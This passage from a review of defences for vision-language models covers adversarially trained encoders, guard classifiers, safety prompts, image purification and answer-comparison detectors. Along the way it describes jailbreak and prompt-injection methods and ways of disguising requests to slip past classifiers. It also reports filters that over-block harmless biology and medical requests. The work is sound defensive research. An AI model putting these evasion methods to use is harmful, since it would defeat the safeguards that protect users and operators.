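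Later methods add to this target or replace it. *SLADE* (Hossain and Imteaj, 2025) compares features of individual patches as well as of the whole picture. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DAFT, which keeps FARE's target and also trains the encoder to place each perturbed picture closer to its own caption than to the most similar wrong caption in the batch.

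Two other studies examined encoders whose main training used perturbed images throughout. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained one such encoder, ΔCLIP, from scratch on images and captions from the web. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) built new versions of LLaVA around existing encoders of this kind.

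### What robust encoders gain and lose

The table compares each robust encoder with ordinary CLIP inside a version of LLaVA 1.5. The attacks were white-box, with a budget of 4/255. COCO is a captioning benchmark whose scores measure how closely a caption matches captions written by people, and they can exceed 100. TextVQA consists of questions about text in pictures. Each cell gives the score with ordinary CLIP, then with the robust encoder.

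| Robust encoder | COCO, clean | COCO, attacked | TextVQA, clean | TextVQA, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARE | 115.5 → 102.4 | 3.1 → 40.9 | 37.1% → 27.6% | 0% → 10.9% |
| ΔCLIP | 121.7 → 120.1 | 4.4 → 100.1 | 37.0% → 42.7% | 0% → 29.8% |
| SLADE | 125.9 → 126.3 | 17.5 → 96.3 | not reported | not reported |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, tested by Malik and colleagues | 121.3 → 120.3 | 12.9 → 102.3 | 42.9% → 39.0% | 6.2% → 29.5% |
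| DAFT | 121.6 → 105.3 | 4.1 → 48.1 | 45.3% → 25.2% | 0% → 8.7% |

The rows are not directly comparable because the researchers used attacks of different strengths. Hossain and Imteaj also tested FARE, and its COCO score under attack was 90.5, compared with 40.9 in the original paper. They used a larger LLaVA model, and their attack was probably weaker too, since even ordinary CLIP scored 17.5 under it. SLADE's lead over FARE in the same test, 96.3 to 90.5, is a better guide to its value than the gap between their rows in the table.

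FARE and DAFT made models more robust but substantially reduced their ordinary abilities, reading most of all. DAFT lowered accuracy on clean images by 20 points on TextVQA, which tests reading, but by only five on OKVQA, which tests general knowledge. One likely reason is that recognising letters depends on fine detail, and adversarial training teaches an encoder to ignore small changes. DAFT is among the newest of these methods but improved only slightly on FARE. In its researchers' own comparison, it averaged 24.5% accuracy under attack across four benchmarks, compared with 23.6% for FARE, and was slightly less accurate on clean images.

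The encoders trained on perturbed images throughout their main training did far better. The table overstates ΔCLIP's apparent improvement in reading, because ΔCLIP is a larger encoder than the one it is compared with and takes higher-resolution images. It scored 45.1% on TextVQA, compared with 46.1% for an ordinary CLIP encoder that takes images of the same size.

Malik and colleagues provide a fairer test, because AdvXLCLIP-L is the same size as the ordinary CLIP encoder and the version of FARE they compared it with. On clean pictures, average question-answering accuracy was 54.6% with ordinary CLIP, 51.9% with AdvXLCLIP-L and 48.5% with FARE. Under a stronger attack at 8/255, accuracy fell to zero, 25.9% and 14.2% respectively. AdvXLCLIP-L lost less accuracy on clean pictures than FARE and was more accurate under attack, but the attack still roughly halved its accuracy.

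Malik and colleagues also tried adversarial training on the rest of LLaVA. With AdvXLCLIP-L as the encoder, this raised accuracy under the strong attack from 25.9% to 30.2% and lowered clean accuracy from 51.9% to 49.4%. With ordinary CLIP, it lowered clean accuracy from 54.5% to 36.5% and gave no protection. Wang, Xie and colleagues also tried it with ordinary CLIP, and their model broke down completely. Adversarial training of the language model is therefore worth trying only with a robust encoder.

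### Protection against jailbreaks

A robust encoder can limit how much a perturbed image increases a model's compliance with harmful requests, but it can't teach the model to refuse them. Schlarmann and colleagues gave LLaVA 1.5 forty harmful requests. With unaltered pictures, it gave harmful answers to 12 of them with ordinary CLIP and 13 with FARE. Pictures perturbed at 16/255 raised the count to 24 with ordinary CLIP but only to 15 with FARE. The researchers called this test preliminary and said it might overestimate the protection.

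Hossain and Imteaj found less benefit from FARE. They made jailbreak pictures on MiniGPT-4 and tried them on a larger LLaVA model. Averaged over several kinds of toxic output, the model's toxicity rate was 20.8% with ordinary CLIP, 21.0% with FARE and 14.1% with SLADE. Jailbreak pictures often transfer poorly between models, so the perturbations may have had little effect on LLaVA with ordinary CLIP, leaving little for FARE to remove.

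Adversarial training also does not make a model resistant to readable words in an image. When Wang, Xie and colleagues attacked their most robust models with a budget of 16/255, the optimised images began to show fragments of the sentence that the attacker wanted the model to write. Subtle patterns no longer worked well, so the optimisation had started to produce text-in-image attacks. The researchers suggest including such attacks in training.

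Resistance to perturbations also does not make an encoder more reliable in general. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested models on natural variation in pictures, in tasks including classification and question answering, and found that robust CLIP did worse than ordinary CLIP in most cases.

### Must robustness cost accuracy?

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a simple task in which a trade-off between robustness and accuracy is mathematically unavoidable. Each example has a label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and $d+1$ features. The first feature is strong but imperfect. It equals $y$ with probability $p$, say 0.95, and $-y$ otherwise. The other $d$ features are weak. Each is drawn from a bell curve with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1, where $\eta$ is tiny.

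A single weak feature barely predicts the label, but the average of the weak features predicts it well. Averaging leaves the mean at $\eta y$ and shrinks the standard deviation to $1/\sqrt d$. If $\eta = 3/\sqrt d$, the average has the right sign more than 99% of the time, so a classifier that uses only the weak features is more accurate than one that uses only the strong feature.

An attacker who can change every feature by $2\eta$ can shift the mean of each weak feature from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$, so the weak features look exactly as they would for the opposite label. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 pixel values, and with that many features $2\eta$ is about 0.015. This is far too small to flip the strong feature, which is always $+1$ or $-1$.

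Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with standard accuracy $1-\delta$ has robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta .$$

Here $\delta$ is the classifier's error rate on clean examples, not a perturbation as before. With $p=0.95$ and $\delta=0.01$, the bound is $19\times 0.01$, so a classifier that is 99% accurate on clean examples is at most 19% accurate under attack.

This happens because the classifier cannot distinguish two situations. Suppose the strong feature points to $+1$ and the weak features point to $-1$. On clean data, this conflict arises when the strong feature is wrong, which happens 5% of the time. Under attack, it arises when the strong feature is right and the attacker has reversed the weak ones, which happens 95% of the time. The classifier must follow the strong feature to be right under attack, but each time it does so in a conflict on clean data,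 it makes an error. If it may misclassify only 1% of clean examples, it can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of conflicts, so it classifies at most 19% of attacked examples correctly (a fifth of 95%).

A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without an attacker, which is the highest robust accuracy the bound allows for $\delta=0.05$. Lowering clean accuracy from 99% to 95% therefore raises the ceiling on robust accuracy from 19% to 95%.

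More data cannot help within this model, because even a classifier built from the exact probabilities faces the same conflict. But the result depends on strong assumptions: the strong feature is imperfect, no other feature is both reliable and hard to alter, and the attacker can reverse all the weak features at once. Together these rule out any classifier that is both highly accurate and robust. They may not hold for real pictures, since people easily recognise a perturbed cat. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than machines on some benchmarks, possibly because machines use fragile features that people ignore.

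*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) challenged the idea that real image datasets force a choice between accuracy and robustness. If any two pictures with different labels differ by more than $2\epsilon$ in at least one pixel value, no picture can be within $\epsilon$ of both, so a classifier could in principle label every perturbed version correctly. According to *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022), the 2020 paper measured these distances on several image datasets and found them large enough for the usual values of $\epsilon$.

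This argument doesn't refute the theorem. In Tsipras and colleagues' task, an attacker can make examples of one class look like examples of the other, which the separation condition rules out. The argument does show that the theorem may not apply to common image benchmarks, in which case current training methods cause the gap. But it proves only that a suitable classifier exists, and finding one through training may still be very hard.

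Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a model's error under attack into natural error, the mistakes it makes on clean pictures, and boundary error, the pictures it gets right until someone perturbs them. In DAFT's classification tests, ordinary CLIP had a natural error of about 24% and a boundary error of 76%, so it got everything wrong under attack at 4/255. DAFT raised natural error to about 43% but cut boundary error to 34%, for a total error of 77% under attack. Developers can adjust this balance through the perturbation budget used in training. FARE trained at 2/255 instead of 4/255 scored 109.9 instead of 102.4 on clean COCO pictures, but 31.0 instead of 40.9 under attack at 4/255.

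Results from recent encoders suggest that better data can reduce the drop in accuracy on clean pictures. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) found that adversarial fine-tuning on pictures and text from the web made CLIP more robust than earlier methods did, whereas the same kind of training loss on ImageNet brought no improvement. Malik and colleagues' size-matched results also show that much of FARE's drop in accuracy on clean pictures was avoidable, though not that all of it was. Even the best models in these tests are far less accurate under attack than on clean pictures, so researchers still have room to improve them before any fundamental limit on accuracy becomes the main obstacle.

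### Compute, weights and repeated work

Methods of adversarial training differ greatly in how much computation they need. FARE needs about 0.2% of the computation that went into training CLIP, and DAFT ran on two graphics processors. According to Wang, Xie and colleagues, adversarial training from scratch often adds five to ten times the computation of ordinary training. Training ΔCLIP involved processing about 5.8 billion samples and took a week on a large cluster of Google's AI chips. Adversarial training of the rest of the model then took a day and a half on 32 graphics processors. The methods that best preserve accuracy are therefore realistic mainly for large developers, although smaller ones can use the encoders if someone publishes them.

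Safety fine-tuning takes much less computation, because it needs only hundreds or thousands of examples. Most of the work goes into writing good responses and checking for over-refusal afterwards.

All these methods require access to the model's weights. A company that uses a closed model through an API has to rely on the provider to replace the image encoder or choose the loss for safety training.

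Even with access to the weights, a defence built for one model may not work in another. Schlarmann and colleagues could put the same FARE encoder into LLaVA and OpenFlamingo because both used the same version of CLIP. Malik and colleagues had to repeat both stages of LLaVA's training to use their better encoders, because the new encoders' vectors didn't match those of the original. A model with a different encoder needs its own robust version, and swapping encoders isn't possible in a model with no separate encoder. Yousaf and colleagues expect a similar drawback with self-written safety data, since different models may need different guidance.

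Researchers have also run most of these experiments on LLaVA 1.5, a small model from 2023. No one knows whether a leading current model would lose as little accuracy as LLaVA did with AdvXLCLIP-L, and finding out would mean repeating the most expensive training at a much larger scale.

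## Why operators add defences at inference time

A company that runs a VLM as a service often cannot retrain it, and the model's developer may not want to wait for another round of training. Either can instead add a defence around the model or change how the model runs. An operator can install such a defence quickly, apply it only to certain users or subjects, and remove it if it blocks too many harmless requests.

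### Speed, control and reversibility

*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026), which deals with text, illustrates the time saved. Its defence adds one fixed example of safe behaviour to the prompt, which lengthened a small language model's response time by about 0.05 seconds, while two defences based on training took 4.2 and 5.5 hours to prepare. A few hours is not prohibitive, but a developer who changes a model's weights also has to check that its other abilities still work. Customers of a closed model cannot change its weights, but they can still add text to the prompt.

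Anthropic relied on this speed in June 2026. The US government imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 three days after its release, having learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around its safeguards against hacking. Anthropic suspended the model for all users and trained a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published 18 days after the order, reports that the classifier blocked the researchers' technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. Because it was built to stop that particular technique, the episode shows how fast a developer can close a known gap, but not how well the classifier would handle a new attack.

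Loosening a filter can be almost as quick. Anthropic released Fable 5 with nearly all biology questions blocked because it feared the model could help someone develop a biological weapon. Two months later, it rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut blocked biology requests by about 85% in testing, which suggests that most of the requests blocked originally were ones the company was willing to answer. Anthropic says that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Users with questions about other subjects got the model sooner, but the filter wrongly blocked ordinary medical questions.

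Operators can also vary strictness by user. Anthropic gave a few trusted organisations Claude Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards. Its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* mentions using "account trust signals" to reduce unnecessary blocks. OpenAI makes GPT-6 Astra refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it considers high-risk. This defence is only partly applied at inference time, because OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the company trained the model to have an adjustable boundary and chooses the setting while the model is in use.

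### Where each defence acts

Inference-time defences differ in how much access they require. Anyone can rewrite a prompt or clean up a picture before sending it, but steering requires access to the model's internal state.

The delays these defences add are hard to compare because researchers use different models and hardware. The table's figures come from three papers. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Awareness Injection*, timed several defences against an undefended average of 2.35 seconds per query. *Localize and Neutralize* (2026) had an undefended baseline of 3.28 seconds. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) timed five models with a defence that uses a harmfulness detector. Each percentage is the increase in time compared with the same model without the defence.

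| Family | Where it acts | Access it needs | Example and added delay | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Text sent with the request | Ability to add text | AdaShield: 22% | Wang and colleagues |
| Input changes | Picture, before the model reads it | The picture only | DiffPure, which cleans the picture with a separate image model: 120% | *Localize and Neutralize* |
| Guard models | Request, reply or both | The model's inputs and outputs | Harmfulness detector: 9% to 18% | *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* |
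| Steering | Vectors inside the model | The model's internal state | ShiftDC: 54% | Wang and colleagues |
| Decoding | Choice of each next token | Probabilities of possible tokens | CoCA: 118% | Wang and colleagues |
| Longer reasoning | Reasoning before the answer | A reasoning model with adjustable effort | Grows with the amount of reasoning | No comparable figure |

These figures are examples, not typical values for each family. Wang and colleagues' own method, which also changes vectors inside the model, added only 13% to the running time. *Localize and Neutralize* reports that its own method added 7%, while the slowest defence in its tests took 25.35 seconds per query, nearly eight times as long as the undefended model. Each paper found its own method the fastest, so independent timings would be useful.

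The delay a defence adds can also depend on whether the request is harmful. Long, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, timed defences on 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests. When they combined a safety instruction with further training, the average time for a harmful request fell from 3.51 to 1.89 seconds, because refusals are short, but the average for a harmless request rose from 3.56 to 4.34 seconds. An operator who timed only harmful requests would miss this slowdown.

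### The layers developers use

Large developers use both training and inference-time defences. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes three layers of protection against hacking: refusals learned in training, classifiers that check requests and replies, and later analysis that looks for misuse. The later analysis can't stop a reply the user has already received, but it can reveal a pattern across many conversations. OpenAI also strengthened the trained layer. In OpenAI's tests of hacking jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

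Whenever Astra uses tools, a separate monitor checks its reasoning and actions. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or the coding agent Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through the API stops. OpenAI warns that these checks will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks that seem unrelated to hacking.

OpenAI's picture generator has checks at more points. It accepts pictures for editing as well as text, so a harmful request can arrive in either. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes how a language model first refuses requests that break the rules. A second model, which can reason about both pictures and text, then checks everything that goes into the generator, as well as the finished picture before the user sees it.

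OpenAI tested the whole system with prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. One of the generator's two versions, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, produced an acceptable picture for 77.0% of them, the safeguards blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% produced an unsafe picture. For sexual content, the safeguards blocked 89.1% of prompts, and 0.52% produced an unsafe picture. For other subjects, the generator usually produced a harmless picture. For violent and non-violent wrongdoing, for example, the safeguards blocked only 10.2% of prompts, and 2.86% produced an unsafe picture. The card does not report how often the safeguards blocked harmless prompts. The attack prompts were also fixed, so an attacker who adapts to the defences might succeed more often.

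When Anthropic's classifiers block a Fable request, they usually pass it to a less capable model instead of refusing it. Biology and chemistry requests go to Claude Opus 5, and requests about offensive hacking go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic blocks outright any attempt to extract the model's private reasoning. The user still gets an answer in most cases, so a false alarm does less harm. This lets Anthropic use a wide "safety margin", its term for blocking requests that are probably harmless but slightly suspicious. The classifiers check everything the model reads, so a file or search result can trigger the switch even if the user typed nothing suspicious. The switch can also create a weakness, as the injection tests on coding agents showed.

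### Combining defences

Layered defences help most when they miss different attacks. Suppose two filters each miss 10% of attacks and wrongly block 1% of harmless requests, and the operator blocks whatever either one flags. If their errors are unrelated, together they miss 1% of attacks and wrongly block about 2% of harmless requests. If the same disguise gets attacks past both filters, the second adds false alarms but little protection.

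Long and colleagues studied how defences combine when they change the model or its input. They asked LLaVA 1.5 whether it would answer or refuse each request, and recorded the probability $p$ that it gave to refusing. The mean shift of a defence over a set of requests $D$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\in D}\big[p_{\text{defended}}(x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{x\in D}\big[p_{\text{undefended}}(x)\big].$$

The researchers calculated the probability of refusal separately for harmful and harmless requests, and measured how far apart the two sets of probabilities were. Safety instructions and further training raised both sets without necessarily separating them, which the researchers call a safety shift. Having the model first describe the picture or state the user's intention separated the two sets, which they call harmfulness discrimination. Random changes to the picture or text had little effect.

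They then tested 28 defences and combinations on real answers. The table shows some of the results for the smaller LLaVA 1.5 model, which has 7 billion parameters. The *MOSSBench* requests are the harmless ones that look alarming.

| Defence | Harmful refused, MM-SafetyBench | Harmless answered, MM-SafetyBench | Harmful refused, *MOSSBench* | Harmless answered, *MOSSBench* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
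| None | 6% | 98% | 14% | 97% |
| Safety instruction | 12% | 96% | 32% | 96% |
| Stating the intention | 7% | 98% | 20% | 99% |
| Further training | 20% | 95% | 50% | 88% |
| Instruction and training | 56% | 93% | 61% | 72% |
| Instruction and intention | 36% | 97% | 51% | 86% |
| Instruction and caption, picture removed | 96% | 25% | 93% | 16% |

Combining a safety instruction with further training stopped far more MM-SafetyBench attacks than either did alone, but the model then refused over a quarter of the harmless MOSSBench requests. Long and colleagues expected a better balance from combining a defence that raises refusals overall with one that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. This held on MM-SafetyBench, where adding the intention step to the instruction tripled refusals of harmful requests with no loss on harmless ones. On MOSSBench, the same combination did no better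 than further training alone. The distinction between the two effects is useful but doesn't reliably predict which combination will work best.

Replacing the picture with a caption and adding the instruction stopped nearly every attack, but also blocked most legitimate use. The model's MM-Vet score still fell only from 29.1 to 24.4, another sign that ordinary benchmarks can miss severe over-refusal.

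The study has other limits. The researchers identified refusals by searching for keywords, and the model's stated probability of refusing only moderately predicted whether it refused. They also left out separate guard models, which are central to the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic run.

### Longer reasoning as a defence

An operator can often set how much reasoning a model writes out before it answers. In January 2025, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether more reasoning makes attacks fail in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. They gave o1-preview and o1-mini tasks with clear rules, such as solving an arithmetic problem while ignoring a planted instruction to give a wrong answer. They varied both the amount of reasoning and the attacker's effort.

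In many of these tests, the attack success rate fell towards zero as reasoning increased, although the models had no special training against the attacks. The same happened in most settings of a browsing task with instructions planted in a web page. Forty human testers needed an average of 11.0 attempts to break o1-preview at the lowest reasoning level and 22.6 at the highest. More reasoning seems to make a model more likely to apply a learned rule to an unfamiliar case.

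The image tests were less encouraging. A version of o1 that accepts images had to identify what was in unaltered photographs that models find difficult, and in pictures with perturbations of up to 16/255 that an attacker had optimised against Google's Bard chatbot. More reasoning generally improved accuracy on both sets, but also on clean versions of the perturbed pictures, so part of the gain may have come from better recognition in general. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* that the perturbations' success rate fell only from 46% to 39% before levelling off, even though the attack wasn't designed for o1.

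Extra reasoning also did little against ambiguous requests for harmful information. An automated attacker rewrote each request up to 25 times and usually succeeded within a few attempts, however much the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the grading and the model's rules, not a lack of robustness, because the rules may allow a request once its obvious bad intent is removed. At most settings, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical cases, apparently because the model had got stuck in unproductive reasoning. Attackers can also try to make a model reason less.

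Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found a similar pattern in 12 open text-only models. When they raised the reasoning limit from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the share of injected instructions that QwQ-32B ignored rose from 35% to about 75%. But Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of harmful requests at every limit. Longer reasoning looks more promising for protecting agents from injected instructions than for stopping jailbreaks.

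The benefit can reverse if the attacker can read the reasoning. Suppose each token has at least a probability $p_*$ of revealing something harmful, whatever came before it. The chance that $L$ tokens reveal something is then at least

$$1-(1-p_*)^L .$$

With $p_*$ at one in 10,000, this probability is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. In Wu and colleagues' tests, one model's reasoning was free of injected content about 90% of the time at the lowest limit and less than 20% at the highest. A model may do no harm by repeating an injected instruction in its private reasoning, but leaking a password there would be harmful. Hiding the reasoning does not fully solve the problem, because some models call tools while they reason.

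McDonald and colleagues explain the weak results on images by arguing that a model can apply a safety rule only if it still understands the attacked input. Reasoning should therefore help more when the image encoder is already robust. They tested this by asking models to classify the 200 pictures perturbed to fool Bard, with and without written reasoning. Reasoning raised the accuracy of ordinary LLaVA 1.5 from 38.0% to 44.5%, of a version with the robust FARE encoder from 56.0% to 65.5%, and of a version with much more adversarial training from 62.0% to 73.0%. Only the gains for the two robust versions passed the researchers' strict test of statistical significance. With so few pictures, the difference between gains of 6.5 and 9.5 points is by itself weak evidence that reasoning helps robust models more.

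Other experiments support the idea. InternVL 3.5, a larger reasoning model, benefited significantly from thousands of tokens of reasoning only after researchers made its encoder more robust. In a white-box test at 64/255, repeating a safety rule five times in the prompt raised the average number of optimisation steps the attack needed from 25 to 63 for the most robust LLaVA, but only from about 6 to 7 for ordinary LLaVA. Training and inference-time defences may therefore work better together than alone, at least against perturbations.

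### Costs and limits

Extra checks cost money as well as time. OpenAI says monitoring all of Astra's tool use has a "significant compute cost". *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early set of guard models, which Anthropic built against weapons-related jailbreaks, added 23.7% to the computation for each answer and raised refusals in real conversations by 0.38 percentage points.

Better design can reduce both. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Anthropic system that runs a very light check on everything and a more demanding one only on suspicious conversations. It flagged 0.05% of real traffic. It needed about a fortieth of the computation of a single-stage version, which used about 50% more than the early system, so the saving over the early system is roughly 27-fold. This is strong evidence that a guard model needn't be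 slow or intrusive, but it covers one narrow subject, and a filter for every kind of harmful picture would have much more to check.

A more basic objection is that these defences usually leave the model itself as vulnerable as before. Fable 5 can still do what Mythos 5 does, so an attacker who gets past the classifiers and the trained refusals could reach the same abilities. But evading a filter can make the answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two ways of disguising requests and replies. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. The large difference suggests that a skilled attacker could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

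An attacker who downloads an open-weight model doesn't need to disguise a harmful request, because they can run the model without the guard model, safety prompt or steering vector. They can also remove trained refusals, but this takes deliberate work because the refusals are part of the model. An inference-time defence on an open model therefore protects only the service that runs it, where it can stop customers from misusing the model and protect them from images planted by others. A developer that wants protection to survive in downloaded copies has to build it into the weights.

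## Screening and altering inputs and outputs

Some inference-time defences leave the model unchanged. An operator can add a safety instruction to the prompt, alter the picture before the model reads it, replace the picture with a description, or have a second model check the request and the reply. Researchers have tested these methods mainly on small open models from 2023 and 2024, such as LLaVA 1.5 and MiniGPT-4, so those results are better evidence of how each method works than of how well it would protect a current model.

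### Safety instructions in the prompt

A safety instruction tells the model to check both the picture and the typed text for harmful intent, to refuse if it finds any, and to answer normally otherwise. The model has already learned to refuse harmful requests in text, and the instruction is meant to extend this behaviour to words and objects in pictures without further training.

The best-known early example is *AdaShield* (2024), which Wang, Liu and colleagues designed for attacks that put harmful content into the picture, for example as written words. *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025) describes its two versions. The fixed version puts the same manually written instruction before every request. For the adaptive version, a second language model uses a small set of harmful requests to rewrite that instruction many times, building a pool of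 instructions for different kinds of attack. The software then picks the most suitable one for each new request. According to *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), it can also leave the instruction out if the request doesn't resemble any known attack. This should prevent some needless refusals.

Most of the protection comes from the handwritten instruction. In tests by Weng and colleagues on six models, this fixed version cut the average success rate of MM-SafetyBench attacks from 22% to 3.5%, and the adaptive version cut it to 2.0%. The adaptive version also cut the success rate of Hades from 26% to 3%. Hades includes a perturbation, so an instruction may be able to stop a mixed attack if the model can recognise the readable part.

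The wording of the instruction seems to matter a great deal. AdaShield's fixed instruction reduced the attack success rate on LLaVA 1.5 from 27% to 1.5%, whereas the general safety instruction that Long and colleagues tried on the same model and benchmark raised refusals only from 6% to 12%. The two studies scored replies differently, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

An instruction takes little extra computation, but in the tests described earlier AdaShield lengthened responses by about a fifth. Its effect on ordinary ability varied widely between models.

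Instructions do much less against attacks that the model doesn't recognise. *JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested an instruction called Self-reminder on MiniGPT-4, using 400 attacks that had already succeeded against the model, half of them perturbations and half words in pictures. Self-reminder stopped 42 of the 400 attacks and made the model refuse 27 of 600 harmless requests. An instruction also doesn't help when a perturbation makes the model mistake a panda for a dog, because the model detects nothing wrong. For agents, the warnings tested in *VPI-Bench* reduced injections only slightly.

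A developer with access to the model can replace the words of the instruction with a soft prompt, a set of vectors found by training. *The Safety Reminder* (2025) reports that its soft prompt slightly increased refusals of MM-Vet's harmless questions. Customers of a closed model usually can't use a soft prompt, because the service accepts only text and pictures.

### Cleaning the picture

A faint perturbation works because many small changes push the model's output in the same direction, so disturbing enough of them before the model processes the picture can break the attack. JPEG compression does this by dividing the picture into small blocks, describing each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and storing the fine patterns less precisely. Resizing averages neighbouring pixels. Adding noise shifts every pixel value at random, and researchers have also used it to prove guarantees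 about a model's answers.

Text suffers because small letters consist of fine detail too. Suppose the software halves the width and height of a picture, so that each new pixel is the average of four old ones. If a perturbation moves every old value up or down by 8 levels, with no pattern from one pixel to the next, the average typically moves by

$$\frac{8}{\sqrt{4}}=4 \text{ levels},$$

so the perturbation loses half its strength. Now take a black line one pixel wide on a white page. It fills two of the four pixels in each block and comes out grey, with half its former contrast. The small print on an invoice is therefore damaged about as much as the perturbation.

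A line 20 pixels wide, by contrast, stays black except perhaps at its edges. A harmful request in large letters survives the resizing, as does a conspicuous patch. Blurring the picture enough to make the request unreadable would also stop the model from reading signs, forms and screenshots. The calculation assumes that neighbouring changes are unrelated. If all four pixels change in the same way, averaging removes none of the change.

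Xu, Luo and Liu (2026), in *PDA*, measured how much accuracy simple alterations restore. They attacked LLaVA 1.5 with perturbations of up to 2/255, which lowered its accuracy on questions about photographs from 86% to 45%. JPEG compression raised it to 68%, and random alterations to 70%. On ImageNet-D, a classification test made of generated pictures, the attack lowered accuracy from 63% to 25%, and the same two defences raised it to 51% and 55%. These are large gains for so little computation. But the perturbations were small, and the comparison covers only attacked pictures, so it doesn't show how the alterations affect accuracy on unattacked ones.

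Diffusion purification adds enough noise to an image to mask the perturbation, then removes the noise with a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to turn noise into a picture in many small steps. The result resembles the original, but the model has to fill in whatever detail the noise destroyed. More noise can remove stronger perturbations but also destroys more detail. A landscape may look fine afterwards, while a digit on a receipt can come back as a different digit. The process is also slow. DiffPure, a defence of this type, more than doubled the response time in the comparison in the previous section.

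CIDER, which uses denoising to detect attacks rather than to clean the image, also stopped most attacks with larger perturbations in Weng and colleagues' tests. Averaged over the six models, attacks succeeded 4% of the time with perturbations of up to 16/255, 12% with up to 64/255 and 3% with no limit, so CIDER's protection doesn't simply weaken as the perturbation grows. On the larger MiniGPT-4, the 64/255 attack still succeeded 31% of the time.

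CIDER lowered the MM-Vet score of all six models, and InstructBLIP's fell by half, from 0.26 to 0.13. The researchers suspect that CIDER wrongly flagged many clean images as attacks.

### Comparing answers across altered copies

JailGuard also alters the picture, but does so to detect attacks. For each request, it makes eight copies of the picture, each randomly rotated, blurred or reduced to fewer colours, and the model answers the question for every copy. JailGuard then turns each answer into a vector, measures how much the answers differ, and treats the request as an attack if the difference exceeds a threshold.

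The idea is that altering an image disrupts an attack more than a harmless request. If blurring breaks a perturbation, the model may refuse the blurred copy of the image but comply with another, whereas its answers to a harmless question about a beach should be much the same for every copy.

In Zhang and colleagues' own test on MiniGPT-4, JailGuard caught 353 of the 400 attacks but also flagged 124 of the 600 harmless requests, or 21%. If one request in 1,000 were malicious, only about one in 235 of the requests it blocked would be an attack. JailGuard missed 47 attacks in total, so it must have caught at least 153 of the 200 text-in-image attacks. Comparing answers can therefore help against readable words in an image even though cleaning the image does not, probably because rotating or blurring the words changes how the model responds to them.

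The false alarms come partly from questions with many good answers. In a text example from the paper, the model is asked to name a friendly chat group and suggests different names each time. Using more copies makes false alarms more likely, because at least one harmless answer is more likely to differ from the rest. On a smaller sample of pictures, raising the number of copies from 2 to 32 increased the share of attacks caught from 60% to 100%, but for most kinds of alteration, overall accuracy peaked between 6 and 14 copies and then fell.

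Rotation can also change the correct answer. A question about what is on the left of a picture, or what a label says, may get a different answer after the picture is rotated by 90 degrees. This may help explain why JailGuard did so much worse in Weng and colleagues' test, which used rotation alone. In the original paper, the rotation version flagged about 18% of harmless requests to MiniGPT-4, far fewer than it seems to have blocked in the later test.

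JailGuard, by contrast, only slightly reduced LLaVA 1.5's general ability but gave little protection. It lowered the MM-Vet score from 0.31 to 0.29 and the success rate of a 16/255 perturbation from 59% to 47%. If an attack works on all eight copies, the model's harmful answers are similar and JailGuard doesn't detect the attack. Weng and colleagues suggest that it relies too heavily on the model's existing refusals.

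JailGuard needs about eight times as many tokens as a single answer. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a check takes one to two seconds if the system processes all the copies of the input at once. Doing so raised MiniGPT-4's memory use by about a quarter. They recommend four to six copies for operators with less computing power.

### Replacing the picture with a description

A text-trained model may refuse a harmful request once the picture is removed. Gou, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Eyes Closed, Safety On* using VLSafe, a dataset that pairs harmful typed requests with innocent pictures. Four of the five VLMs tested gave harmless replies only about 20% of the time with the pictures, but all five did so nearly every time without them.

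Their defence, ECSO, removes the picture only when something seems wrong:

1. The model answers the request as usual.
2. The software asks the same model whether its answer is harmful. If the model says no, the user gets that answer.
3. If the model says yes, it writes a description of the picture, guided by the user's question.
4. The model answers again from the description and the question, without the picture. An added instruction tells it to be harmless and ethical.

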